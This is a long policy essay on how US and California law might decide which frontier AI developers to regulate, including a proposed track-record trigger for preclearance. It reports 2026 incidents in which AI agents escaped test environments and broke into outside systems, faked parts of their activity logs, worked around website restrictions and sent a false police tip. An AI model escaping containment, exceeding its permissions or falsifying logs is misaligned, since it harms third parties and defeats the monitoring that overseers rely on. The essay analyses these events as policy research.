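The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a longer House discussion draft released in June 2026. That draft defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that existing state laws also define large developers by revenue alone. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill on July 23, after adding AI spending to the test and creating another tier.

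| Tier | Test | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has started training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; get an annual outside audit; register; summarize risks from internal use, normally every three months |
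| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a government-licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

A company that earns $30 million a year and spends $2 billion a year on developing AI would not count as large under California's law or the June draft. But the FRONTIER Act would put it in the middle tier, because over three years it would have earned $90 million and spent $6 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace* highlights the Act's use of spending, since a lab with modest sales can be building the most powerful models.

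The bill still has a gap, because a company has to meet both the spending and revenue tests. A lab that spent $4 billion a year and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier. If it kept its models to itself, it would only have to report incidents, with no releases to report, no framework to publish and no auditor. Revenue is an odd condition for a rule meant partly for risks inside the company. The revenue test also has almost no effect on conglomerates, since the bill counts total sales, including those of affiliates, rather than sales of AI.

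One provision bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a registration requirement rather than an approval process, because the provision gives the Commerce Department no grounds for rejecting a complete statement.

A separate part of the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a fresh finding. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. The government would therefore have to persuade the hearing officer, whereas in McComb the city had to persuade the Justice Department. Compute would determine only which developers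 the Secretary's power covers.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. The July bill would have displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws, but Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act both rely on independent verification organizations to assess models.

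The SAFE AI Act would use its government evaluators instead. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models." Compute is the most obvious input, so the government could cap the same quantity that other laws use only to decide which companies to cover.

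The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office calls the covered companies "frontier labs" and promises a law that adapts as the technology changes, but it gives no compute figure. Because the bill is so powerful, its definition of a frontier lab will be among its most important lines.

### Is compute a good proxy?

Heim and Koessler add that compute thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer that shrinks its training run to stay under one usually ends up with a less capable model. They also note that compute tracks cost, so the rule falls on companies that can afford to comply. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 33-day run in the example above would cost about $80 million, so no university lab will cross the threshold by accident. Rep. Scott Franklin, who cosponsored the July bill, said it focused on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin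 offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models trained on better data have repeatedly beaten older, larger ones. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason longer, giving it tools, or having it produce many answers and picking the best, which adds little or nothing to the training total. She advises governments that use thresholds anyway to adjust them over time and to combine compute with other measures in an index of risk.

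Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this criticism. Heim and Koessler recommend the thresholds only as a first filter, and they never claimed that a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations is dangerous while one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ is safe. A first filter handles false alarms well, because a later test can clear a harmless model. It handles misses less well, because the law never requires testing a small model that falls below the threshold, even if it has dangerous abilities.

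Hooker's objection still holds in a narrower form. How serious it is depends on whether the law has another way to cover a small but dangerous model. In Europe, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. California's law and the July FRONTIER Act have no such provision, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but never lower them. Compute seems a reasonable way to choose which developers to look at first, but a poor basis for exempting the rest.

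### Why developers use tests and laws use totals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that ties stronger precautions to a model's tested abilities, such as how much it helps someone trying to make a biological weapon, rather than to training compute. The number of operations used to train a model cannot show whether it has these abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and misuse protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons assistance.

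But Anthropic could act on "cannot rule out" because it was regulating itself. With a law, a judge has to be able to decide, possibly years later, whether the law covered a company on a particular day. Test scores are awkward evidence for this because they depend on how hard the testers tried, including the prompts they wrote and the tools they gave the model. The developer usually runs the tests, and if scoring above a certain level would bring expensive duties, it has a reason not to try very hard. Testing also can't begin until there is a model.

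In practice, compute and capability thresholds work together. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy used compute to decide when to test a model's capabilities. A model needed a full assessment if it had four times the effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) of the last model assessed, or if it had accumulated six months of further training. The FRONTIER Act similarly uses compute and money to determine which developers must publish a framework, and that framework must identify the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

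That leaves the developer to set the most important threshold. One company might restrict a model at a level of ability that a competitor considers acceptable. The bill would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could narrow these differences, but it does not itself specify a level of ability at which a developer must stop.

### Covering companies by what they spend

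*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating companies based on their own characteristics, such as very high annual spending on AI research and development, instead of on the models they train. (Ball has since joined OpenAI.) Bank supervision works somewhat like this. Supervisors watch large banks more closely because of their size and examine how those banks manage risk, but they don't approve every loan.

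Many worries about frontier AI concern the company as a whole. Thieves might steal its model weights or research secrets, or it might use an unreleased model for its own research, with no customers to notice problems. Rules for individual models are poorly suited to these risks and invite arguments about whether a heavily retrained model is a new one. A company's annual spending stays the same however it divides its chips among projects, and accountants already audit it.

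Spending is a less direct measure of danger than compute. A company might spend billions on self-driving cars and never build anything that could help with a cyberattack. Another might build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by starting from one that someone else paid to train. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation as well as training, so a developer just under a tier could move into it by hiring more safety testers. At a billion dollars this will seldom change a developer's tier, but a drafter could easily leave those costs out.

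The FRONTIER Act is a compromise between the two ideas. It applies only to companies that train a model above 10²⁶ operations, and a company's finances then determine the extent of its duties. This exempts a carmaker that trains no such model and focuses the expensive duties on companies that can bear them. But a developer that spends heavily without ever crossing the compute threshold has no duties under the act. California's law is already in force, yet *Trust but Verify* lists which companies should be covered among the choices the state still faces in carrying it out.

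### Approval with no published trigger

While Congress debated thresholds in 2026, the executive branch began approving releases without announcing a threshold. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber abilities. Before that, administration officials had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and trying to override state safety laws. The June executive order and the export controls on two Anthropic models followed the announcement.

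Before the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 that month, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's abilities and told officials which partners would get access. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company was working with the government toward general release as fast as it could. The Center for American Progress treats the go-ahead that Axios reported on July 8 as the point when government approval became an established practice.

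The reason GPT-5.6 was brought into this process is not public. The sequence of events suggests it was tested ability, especially in hacking, since the shift began with Mythos and the June order called for classified cyber tests. But no threshold has been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials were reacting to the model's abilities, the company's track record, their opinion of the company, or something else.

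Officials may well have preferred it that way. They could examine the model itself instead of a proxy, and they acted within weeks, when Congress had passed no law on the subject. OpenAI got its answer in about two weeks, but it had no equivalent of the county's 60-day deadline, because no published rule entitled it to an answer by any date.

According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force in October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December the force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month.

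The bills in Congress treat this arrangement differently. The MONITOR Act would in effect write it into law, as Hashim and colleagues observe. The July FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and would have required a written finding for each order. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in the fall might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Almost any published rule would give the government less discretion than an unwritten power to block releases.

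## What a track-record trigger for AI developers would consist of

No AI law or bill described so far would put a developer under preclearance because of its past conduct. Those that require testing or approval before release apply to developers based on the size of what they build, or leave the definition open. New York comes closest, with a maximum fine that rises to $3 million after repeat violations, according to Eastgate Software, a software company that publishes a guide to American AI law. A developer with a bad record there can be fined more for its next offense but still doesn't need permission to train or release a model.

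The most serious AI incident of 2026 did not push legislators toward a record trigger either. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke out of an OpenAI test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Two days after OpenAI announced the breach, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended emergency shutdown powers, independent testing and state-written baseline standards. The standards would bind all AI companies, including those with clean records (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

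Among research papers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a track-record trigger. It proposes that outside auditors examine every frontier developer periodically and carry out extra reviews after major changes, including serious incidents. But the developer would not have to wait for the auditors' approval after an incident.

A legislature that wanted a track-record trigger would therefore have to create one, starting by deciding what counts against a developer.

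### Events that could count

The obvious candidate is the critical safety incident, which developers already have to report under state law. California's definition, which the law firm O’Melveny summarizes, has four branches:

- Someone gets at a model's weights without authorization, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
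- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to draw out that behavior.

Only the last branch can apply before anyone suffers harm. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, one amendment to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm." The same limit would be a bad choice for a record trigger, because few developers will ever have two fatal accidents, and it would be wrong to wait for the second. The FRONTIER Act's definition, which mostly does not require harm, is a better starting point.

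Near misses are more useful to count than disasters because they happen more often and can expose the same weak controls. One example is a developer's system entering an outside organization's computers without permission, whether or not it does damage. The trigger should probably count only incidents involving systems that the developer itself is running. If it also counted crimes that customers commit with a released model, a popular product could have a worse record than a less popular one with weaker safeguards.

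Proved breaches of law are the clearest evidence of a poor track record, but they take the longest to establish. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. But when he sued OpenAI in November 2026, he relied on older statutes about unfair competition and public nuisance.

Broken safety commitments are harder to judge. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI disputed the group's reading. To settle such a dispute, an official has to interpret a document that the developer wrote and can rewrite. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI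 companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Openly withdrawing a promise differs from breaking it. Counting broken promises toward coverage would also lead companies to make vaguer ones.

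False statements to regulators should count more than anything else in the record, because the rest of the trigger depends on what the developer tells the government. SB 53 already prohibits misleading statements about compliance unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A sensible rule might cover a developer after two accidents or one deliberate false statement.

### What the reporting laws have yielded

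California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell law enforcement or another public safety agency, according to the accounting firm KPMG. The law had been in force for more than six months when the agents reached Hugging Face, but it did not require a report.

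The office that receives the reports decided that the hack did not require one. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED notes that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Whether that exclusion applies here is debatable, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive their own developer, and the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

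*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed similar breakouts over the summer, and that none of them triggered a duty to report under the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before asking the state to strengthen it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

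Reports that do arrive will be of little use to outsiders who want to know a company's record. Under the text enacted by the California Legislature, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the Legislature an anonymized, aggregated summary of incidents each year starting in 2027. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The office will know the companies' names, so it could run a track-record trigger, but voters and competitors could not check whether it applied the trigger evenly.

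Europe's rules look broader, because the European Commission's guidance on the AI Act treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents that developers should report. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the guidance does not bind companies or courts. *Trust but Verify* lists things California still has to fix, including getting enough information about serious incidents to the government.

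The public record of incidents in 2026 comes mainly from victims and from developers who chose to speak. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on July 16, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. OpenAI has since published accounts of 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but has acknowledged more than 80 to state investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A trigger that counts published incidents would give developers a reason to publish fewer.

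OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigate the Hugging Face attack. They could examine only activity from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged having noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how good OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. The investigation produced a useful account of what the agents did, but it couldn't cover what a regulator would most need to know to decide whether the company or bad luck was to blame.

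### Finding the facts and counting them

An incident is easiest to establish when the developer admits it. If a company admits that its agents entered somebody else's computers, nobody needs a trial to prove it. For incidents like this, a statute could count the event toward the trigger regardless of fault, and give the developer a short period to show an agency that the event did not happen or was not its doing. Accusations of bad faith, such as lying to a regulator, call for a formal finding after a hearing.

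An agency still needs the power to compel answers when a developer is less forthcoming. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and then served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Nearly seven weeks later, he told a court that OpenAI had answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information," along with blog posts and redacted messages. This is only one side's account, but if it is right, a trigger that requires the full facts can be delayed for a long time. One remedy is to count a refusal to answer a lawful demand as an event in itself.

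A track-record trigger would have to define what counts as one incident. METR found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board and about 700 joined the Hugging Face attack. A statute could count that as 700 incidents or as one. It seems fairest to count everything that results from one failure as a single incident until the developer learns of it. Anything that later happens through the same gap would count separately, because the developer had a chance to close it.

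The statute also has to specify whether an incident is dated from when it happened, when the developer found out, or when the regulator did. The look-back window should run from the date of the event, because otherwise a developer could keep an old incident out of the window by reporting it late. Coverage can begin only once the regulator knows about the incident.

The length of the window matters more for leaving coverage than for entering it. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a 24-month window includes several generations of models while still reflecting the company's current management and practices. A ten-year window, like the one a county seeking bailout had to account for, would reach back to before most of today's AI developers had a product.

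A simple count also does not adjust for how much a developer does. A company that runs a million tests will have more accidents than one that runs a thousand with the same care. Dividing by activity would be fairer in principle, but the developer would have to supply the activity figures, and a low rate would not reduce the harm to the organizations that were broken into.

### Duties and the way out

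A track-record trigger would most naturally require a developer to get approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act. That requirement would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which arose during a test on OpenAI's own network and involved one model that had not yet been released. A duty that begins at release comes too late for a company whose record consists of accidents in its own lab.

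Preclearance under a record trigger works better if it covers only the kind of conduct that triggered it, as when a federal court made Arkansas seek approval only for the kind of voting rule it had abused. For a developer whose agents had escaped from tests, preclearance would cover tests of dangerous abilities with safeguards switched off. The developer would file a description of the model, the safeguards it meant to remove, the barriers between the test and the internet, the people who would monitor the test and could stop it, and the people it would call if something got out. It would also have to show that the failures behind its earlier incidents could not recur.

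Developers run such tests constantly, so a separate filing for each would overwhelm the reviewer. One filing could cover a whole program of tests, with a new one due whenever the developer used a much more capable model or loosened the barriers. The reviewer's deadline would have to be short, perhaps ten working days, because a developer that cannot test a model will know less about its dangers. Reviewers should be able to approve a program with conditions. After its own incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and a reviewer could require the same of a covered company.

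The simplest rule is to end coverage automatically once the window no longer contains two incidents. But that rewards a company for failing to notice incidents, so a better rule would also require an outside auditor to confirm that the developer's monitoring would have caught another one. The agency could keep the power to reopen the case for a year or two, much as the court in Washington could after a county's release.

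### The rule applied to 2026

For example, a rule could place a developer under preclearance after two serious incidents in 24 months. A serious incident would mean that an AI system the developer was running got into an outside organization's computers without permission.

OpenAI had at least three candidate incidents over the summer. In May, agents hijacked a German website, an incident that Reuters tied to OpenAI in September, according to Mission Local. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." The third candidate is the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI reaches two incidents under the rule with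 or without the German website, but the date it does so depends on who knew what.

| Version of the rule | OpenAI comes under preclearance |
|---|---|
| The regulator learns of every incident as it happens | June 2026, or July without the German website |
| The rule also counts escapes that breach nobody's computers | July 21, 2026 |
| The regulator learns when the victim or the public does | September 2026 |
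| The rule uses California's definition of an incident | Never |

The date is July 21 because, a day before its Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The first and third rows use the same definition and differ only in reporting. If OpenAI had detected and reported the May and June incidents promptly, the rule would have covered it before the attack on Hugging Face. Instead, the rule would have covered OpenAI about two months after the attack.

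Under the automatic exit, OpenAI would leave coverage in June 2028 if it had no further incidents, because only the Hugging Face attack would still be in the window.

It is less clear whether the rule covers Anthropic. On October 9 the company reported that its model Claude, during evaluations and internal use, had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. If working around a restriction on someone else's website counts as entering without permission, Anthropic had more than one incident and was covered by October 9 at the latest, but it was not covered if the rule requires real damage.

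One of the events Anthropic disclosed would not count under a trigger that requires a break-in. In July, one of its models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website accepts tips from anyone, so the model did not break into anything. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two months that passed before Anthropic detected and reported it "unacceptable." Covering this kind of event would take a wider phrase, such as an unauthorized action that affects a third party, which would also cover many trivial events.

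By September, Meta had disclosed at least one incident of unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems. A track-record trigger would still not cover Google DeepMind, xAI or the leading Chinese developers. KQED noted in July that none of them had disclosed a similar incident, though this did not mean none had occurred. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, five times the threshold in the American laws. A compute trigger would treat xAI and OpenAI alike, whereas a track-record trigger would require OpenAI to apply for permission to run a test that xAI could start without it.

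A track-record trigger is meant to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, which requires accurate records. But the companies with the most incidents on file in 2026 were also the ones that had published the most about themselves, so the trigger might instead be picking out the companies that disclose more. The evidence so far does not show which it is doing.

### Driverless cars, the nearest working case

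California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can already tighten its control over a self-driving car company because of how the company's cars have performed. A company needs one DMV permit to test cars without a driver and another to deploy them to the public. Every company needs these permits, whatever its history, but its record determines whether it keeps them and on what terms.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, went through this in 2023. In August, after one of its cars collided with a fire truck in San Francisco, the DMV asked it to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. On October 2 a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24 the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits. It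 found that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had not shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had played them the full video.

The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test cars with a person behind the wheel. Cruise never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

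The DMV treated Waymo, Google's sister company, more leniently. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety," Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The restriction applies to both the deployment and the driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo could still drive on city streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the restriction lasts until the company corrects the problems.

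In these cases, the DMV dealt with several of the design problems above. It acted 22 days after the Cruise accident without waiting for a court. It restricted Waymo without requiring an injury first, limited the restriction to the kind of driving that had gone wrong, and made lifting it depend on a repair rather than a set date. It also treated a misleading account of an accident, as well as the accident itself, as grounds for suspension.

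The DMV could do this partly because it had already issued permits that it could restrict. AI developers don't need a license to train or test models, so a legislature would have to create some form of permission that regulators could restrict in response to a bad record. Robotaxis also go wrong in public, where police can see the incidents and bystanders can film them, while an AI agent may go wrong inside a company's network and leave traces that only the company can read.

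The DMV does not act on a fixed number of incidents, and such a rule might have been unfair to Waymo. By the company's own analysis, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers would have had. A two-incident rule would not account for those miles. An official with discretion can consider them, but can also be lenient with a favored company. The unpublished federal review of AI models has the same weakness.

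### Could California's suit put OpenAI under supervision?

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and gave misleading public assurances about monitoring. These allegations cover three of the four kinds of event in a record trigger. The fourth is a proved breach of law, which the suit seeks to establish.

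Bonta wants binding orders to stop the practices and abate the nuisance, restitution, and any profits from the violations. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The penalties would matter little to OpenAI unless a court counted thousands of violations. The orders could matter much more. Under California's unfair competition statute, a judge can issue any orders necessary to prevent the practice from recurring and can appoint a receiver. A judge who found for the state could require specified barriers around dangerous tests and an outside monitor with access to OpenAI's systems, and could keep the case open to enforce both.

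That would be supervision triggered by a track record, similar in form to bail-in. It would become preclearance only if OpenAI needed approval from the monitor or the court before each new round of testing. The relief Xinhua lists does not include such a requirement, and judges are usually reluctant to run a company's research program.

A settlement could go further, since parties can agree to terms that a judge would hesitate to impose, and most jurisdictions under bail-in got there by agreement. Facebook's 2019 settlement of charges that it had violated an earlier Federal Trade Commission privacy order is a partial precedent in technology. Facebook paid $5 billion and agreed to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch, with an outside assessor checking its program. It did the reviews itself and did not need government approval for each product, but because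 of its record it had a duty that its competitors did not.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July. His objection to being singled out would carry more weight if every lab had broken into another company on the scale of Hugging Face. The improvements he cites are an argument for a short period of supervision, and a judge deciding whether an order was still necessary would have to take them seriously.

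Without a settlement, the case will probably be slow. A public nuisance case that California cities and counties brought against paint companies over lead paint began in 2000, reached trial in 2013 and settled in 2019. The state can seek a faster ruling by asking for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case is pending, but it would have to show on an early and incomplete record that it is likely to win. In November, Bonta was still complaining that OpenAI had not given him the full list of incidents.

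## What each trigger prevents, and the problem of the first serious failure

A regulator that cannot examine everyone must choose whom to examine. Economists who study pollution control have worked out when focusing on past offenders saves effort, and which offenses this approach misses.

### Harrington's model

*Regulatory dealing* summarizes a long-standing puzzle in American pollution control. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violators it finds, and those it does pursue face an expected penalty that is small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms comply much of the time. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington suggested that this happens because regulators watch firms with bad records more closely, and those firms comply to escape the extra scrutiny.

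In his model the regulator sorts firms into two groups. Each period it inspects a firm with a clean record with probability p₁, and a flagged firm with a higher probability p₂. Inspectors who catch an unflagged firm violating fine it F and flag it. If they find a flagged firm complying, the regulator releases it with probability u. A flagged firm that gets no inspection, or fails one, stays flagged. (In the full model, which Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, set out, flagged firms can face a higher fine. A single fine is enough to show the mechanism.)

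Complying costs a firm c each period. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar due next period. Let V₁ and V₂ be everything the firm expects to pay from now on if it is unflagged or flagged. A flagged firm that complies pays c and has a p₂ × u chance of starting the next period unflagged:

cost of complying = c + d × [p₂u × V₁ + (1 − p₂u) × V₂]

If it violates, it pays an expected fine of p₂F and certainly stays flagged:

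cost of violating = p₂F + d × V₂

The firm complies when the first cost is no larger than the second, which rearranges to

c − p₂F ≤ d × p₂ × u × (V₂ − V₁)

The left side is how much more the firm pays this period by complying, and the right side is the value of the chance to get off the list. If that chance is worth enough, the firm complies even though the fine alone would not be enough to make it comply.

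Take a compliance cost of 10, a fine of 20, inspection rates of 0.1 and 0.4, a release probability of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. The expected fine for a flagged firm is 8, so complying costs it 2 more than violating in the current period. To find what release is worth, suppose the firm violates whenever it is unflagged and complies whenever it is flagged. Then

V₁ = 2 + 0.9 × (0.1 × V₂ + 0.9 × V₁)

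V₂ = 10 + 0.9 × (0.2 × V₁ + 0.8 × V₂)

These give V₁ ≈ 39.5 and V₂ ≈ 61.1, a gap of about 21.6. The right side of the condition is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 21.6, or about 3.9. That is more than 2, so the flagged firm complies. An unflagged firm that violates faces an expected fine of 2 and an expected cost of 1.9 from being flagged. Complying would cost it 10, so it violates. The assumed plan is therefore the firm's cheapest.

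Each period the inspectors flag a tenth of the unflagged firms and release a fifth of the flagged ones. The flagged share settles at a third of all firms, and those firms comply. The average inspection rate is ⅔ × 0.1 + ⅓ × 0.4 = 0.2. If the regulator inspected every firm at that rate, the expected fine would be 4 against a compliance cost of 10, and no firm would comply.

So the list gets a third of firms to comply without extra inspectors or higher fines. But every firm with a clean record is violating. Such a firm violates for ten periods on average before an inspector catches it, and it starts again once the regulator releases it. Preclearance is stricter with a flagged party than the list in this model, because the reviewer sees every covered act, in effect raising p₂ to 1. But it does not change p₁, the chance that anybody notices a first offense.

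*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001) shows a limit that matters for a record trigger: the list doesn't help a regulator that wants every firm to comply all the time. In this model, a firm that always complies has nothing to fear from a flag, so only the fine for unflagged firms can keep it complying. In the example, the regulator would have to inspect unflagged firms half the time, as it would with no list.

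Friesen also found that a regulator needs fewer inspections if it ignores firms' records when choosing which ones to put on the list. The most efficient scheme adds firms to the list at random, inspects only those on it, and removes a firm as soon as an inspection finds it complying. With the costs and fine above, this scheme keeps a third of firms compliant at an average inspection rate of about 8 percent, compared with about 14 percent for the best-tuned version of Harrington's scheme. Because firms comply mostly to get off the list, a legislature could create some of the same incentive under a capacity trigger by letting covered developers earn lighter treatment through good behavior.

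In theory, a group that habitual offenders can never leave cuts violations dramatically. But Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes fail a compliant firm by mistake, every firm eventually lands in that group, and the regulator ends up inspecting everybody.

Cason and Gangadharan also tested the model on 114 undergraduates who played for money. In the treatment closest to the example, complying cost a flagged player 200, while the expected fine was 150. The theory predicts that flagged players always comply and unflagged players never do. The students complied 63 percent of the time when flagged and 11 percent when unflagged. An earlier experiment by other researchers found 75 and 12 percent. In both experiments, flagging raised compliance, but by less than the theory predicts.

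### Evidence from air pollution

The EPA enforces the Clean Air Act in roughly this way, classifying plants as in compliance, regular violators or high priority violators, with the last status meant for serious or repeated violations. In 2011 a large Texas refinery with a history of minor releases closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the leak made it a high priority violator. After another minor release the next year, regulators doubled the fine because of that status. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control, and in 2013 it returned to ordinary scrutiny.

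| Plant's status | Chance of inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

These averages come from 107,705 plants in the most polluting industries between 2007 and 2013. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used such records to estimate what the escalation achieves. They built a model of a plant that decides each quarter whether to invest in cleaner equipment, because they had no comparison group of plants that regulators treated without regard to record. They used the plants' actual choices, under enforcement that varied by region and industry, to infer how costly plants find investments, fines and high priority status. Then they simulated the same plants under different rules.

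If regulators fined all violators alike and collected the same total, damage from pollution would rise by 164 percent. Keeping the damage constant with uniform fines would take 519 percent more in fines. In an earlier version of the paper, with nearly identical headline figures, damage would rise because plants that find investment expensive would have little reason to fix anything. The share of plants in high priority status would grow from about 1 percent to 30 percent, and inspections would more than double.

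The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The 30 percent has a standard error of about 12 points, and the simulation assumes that plants correctly anticipate how regulators will treat them. The size also depends heavily on plants having different costs. When Blundell and colleagues treated all plants as alike, removing escalation raised pollution damage by only about a fifth. Harrington's model assumes identical firms whose costs the regulator knows, and Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that its conclusions need not hold without those assumptions. In the air-pollution estimates, though, differences between plants made escalation more valuable. A regulator that can't tell in advance which plants will resist complying can learn this from their records.

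The study also confirms that the system is soft on first offenses. In one simulation, regulators charged every violator the full damage its extra pollution caused. The share of plants in ordinary violation fell from 3.4 to 1.6 percent and total pollution damage fell by 13 percent, but average fines were 182 times as high. A regulator that doesn't want to bankrupt refineries over small leaks can reasonably prefer the softer system.

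### When the first failure is the catastrophe

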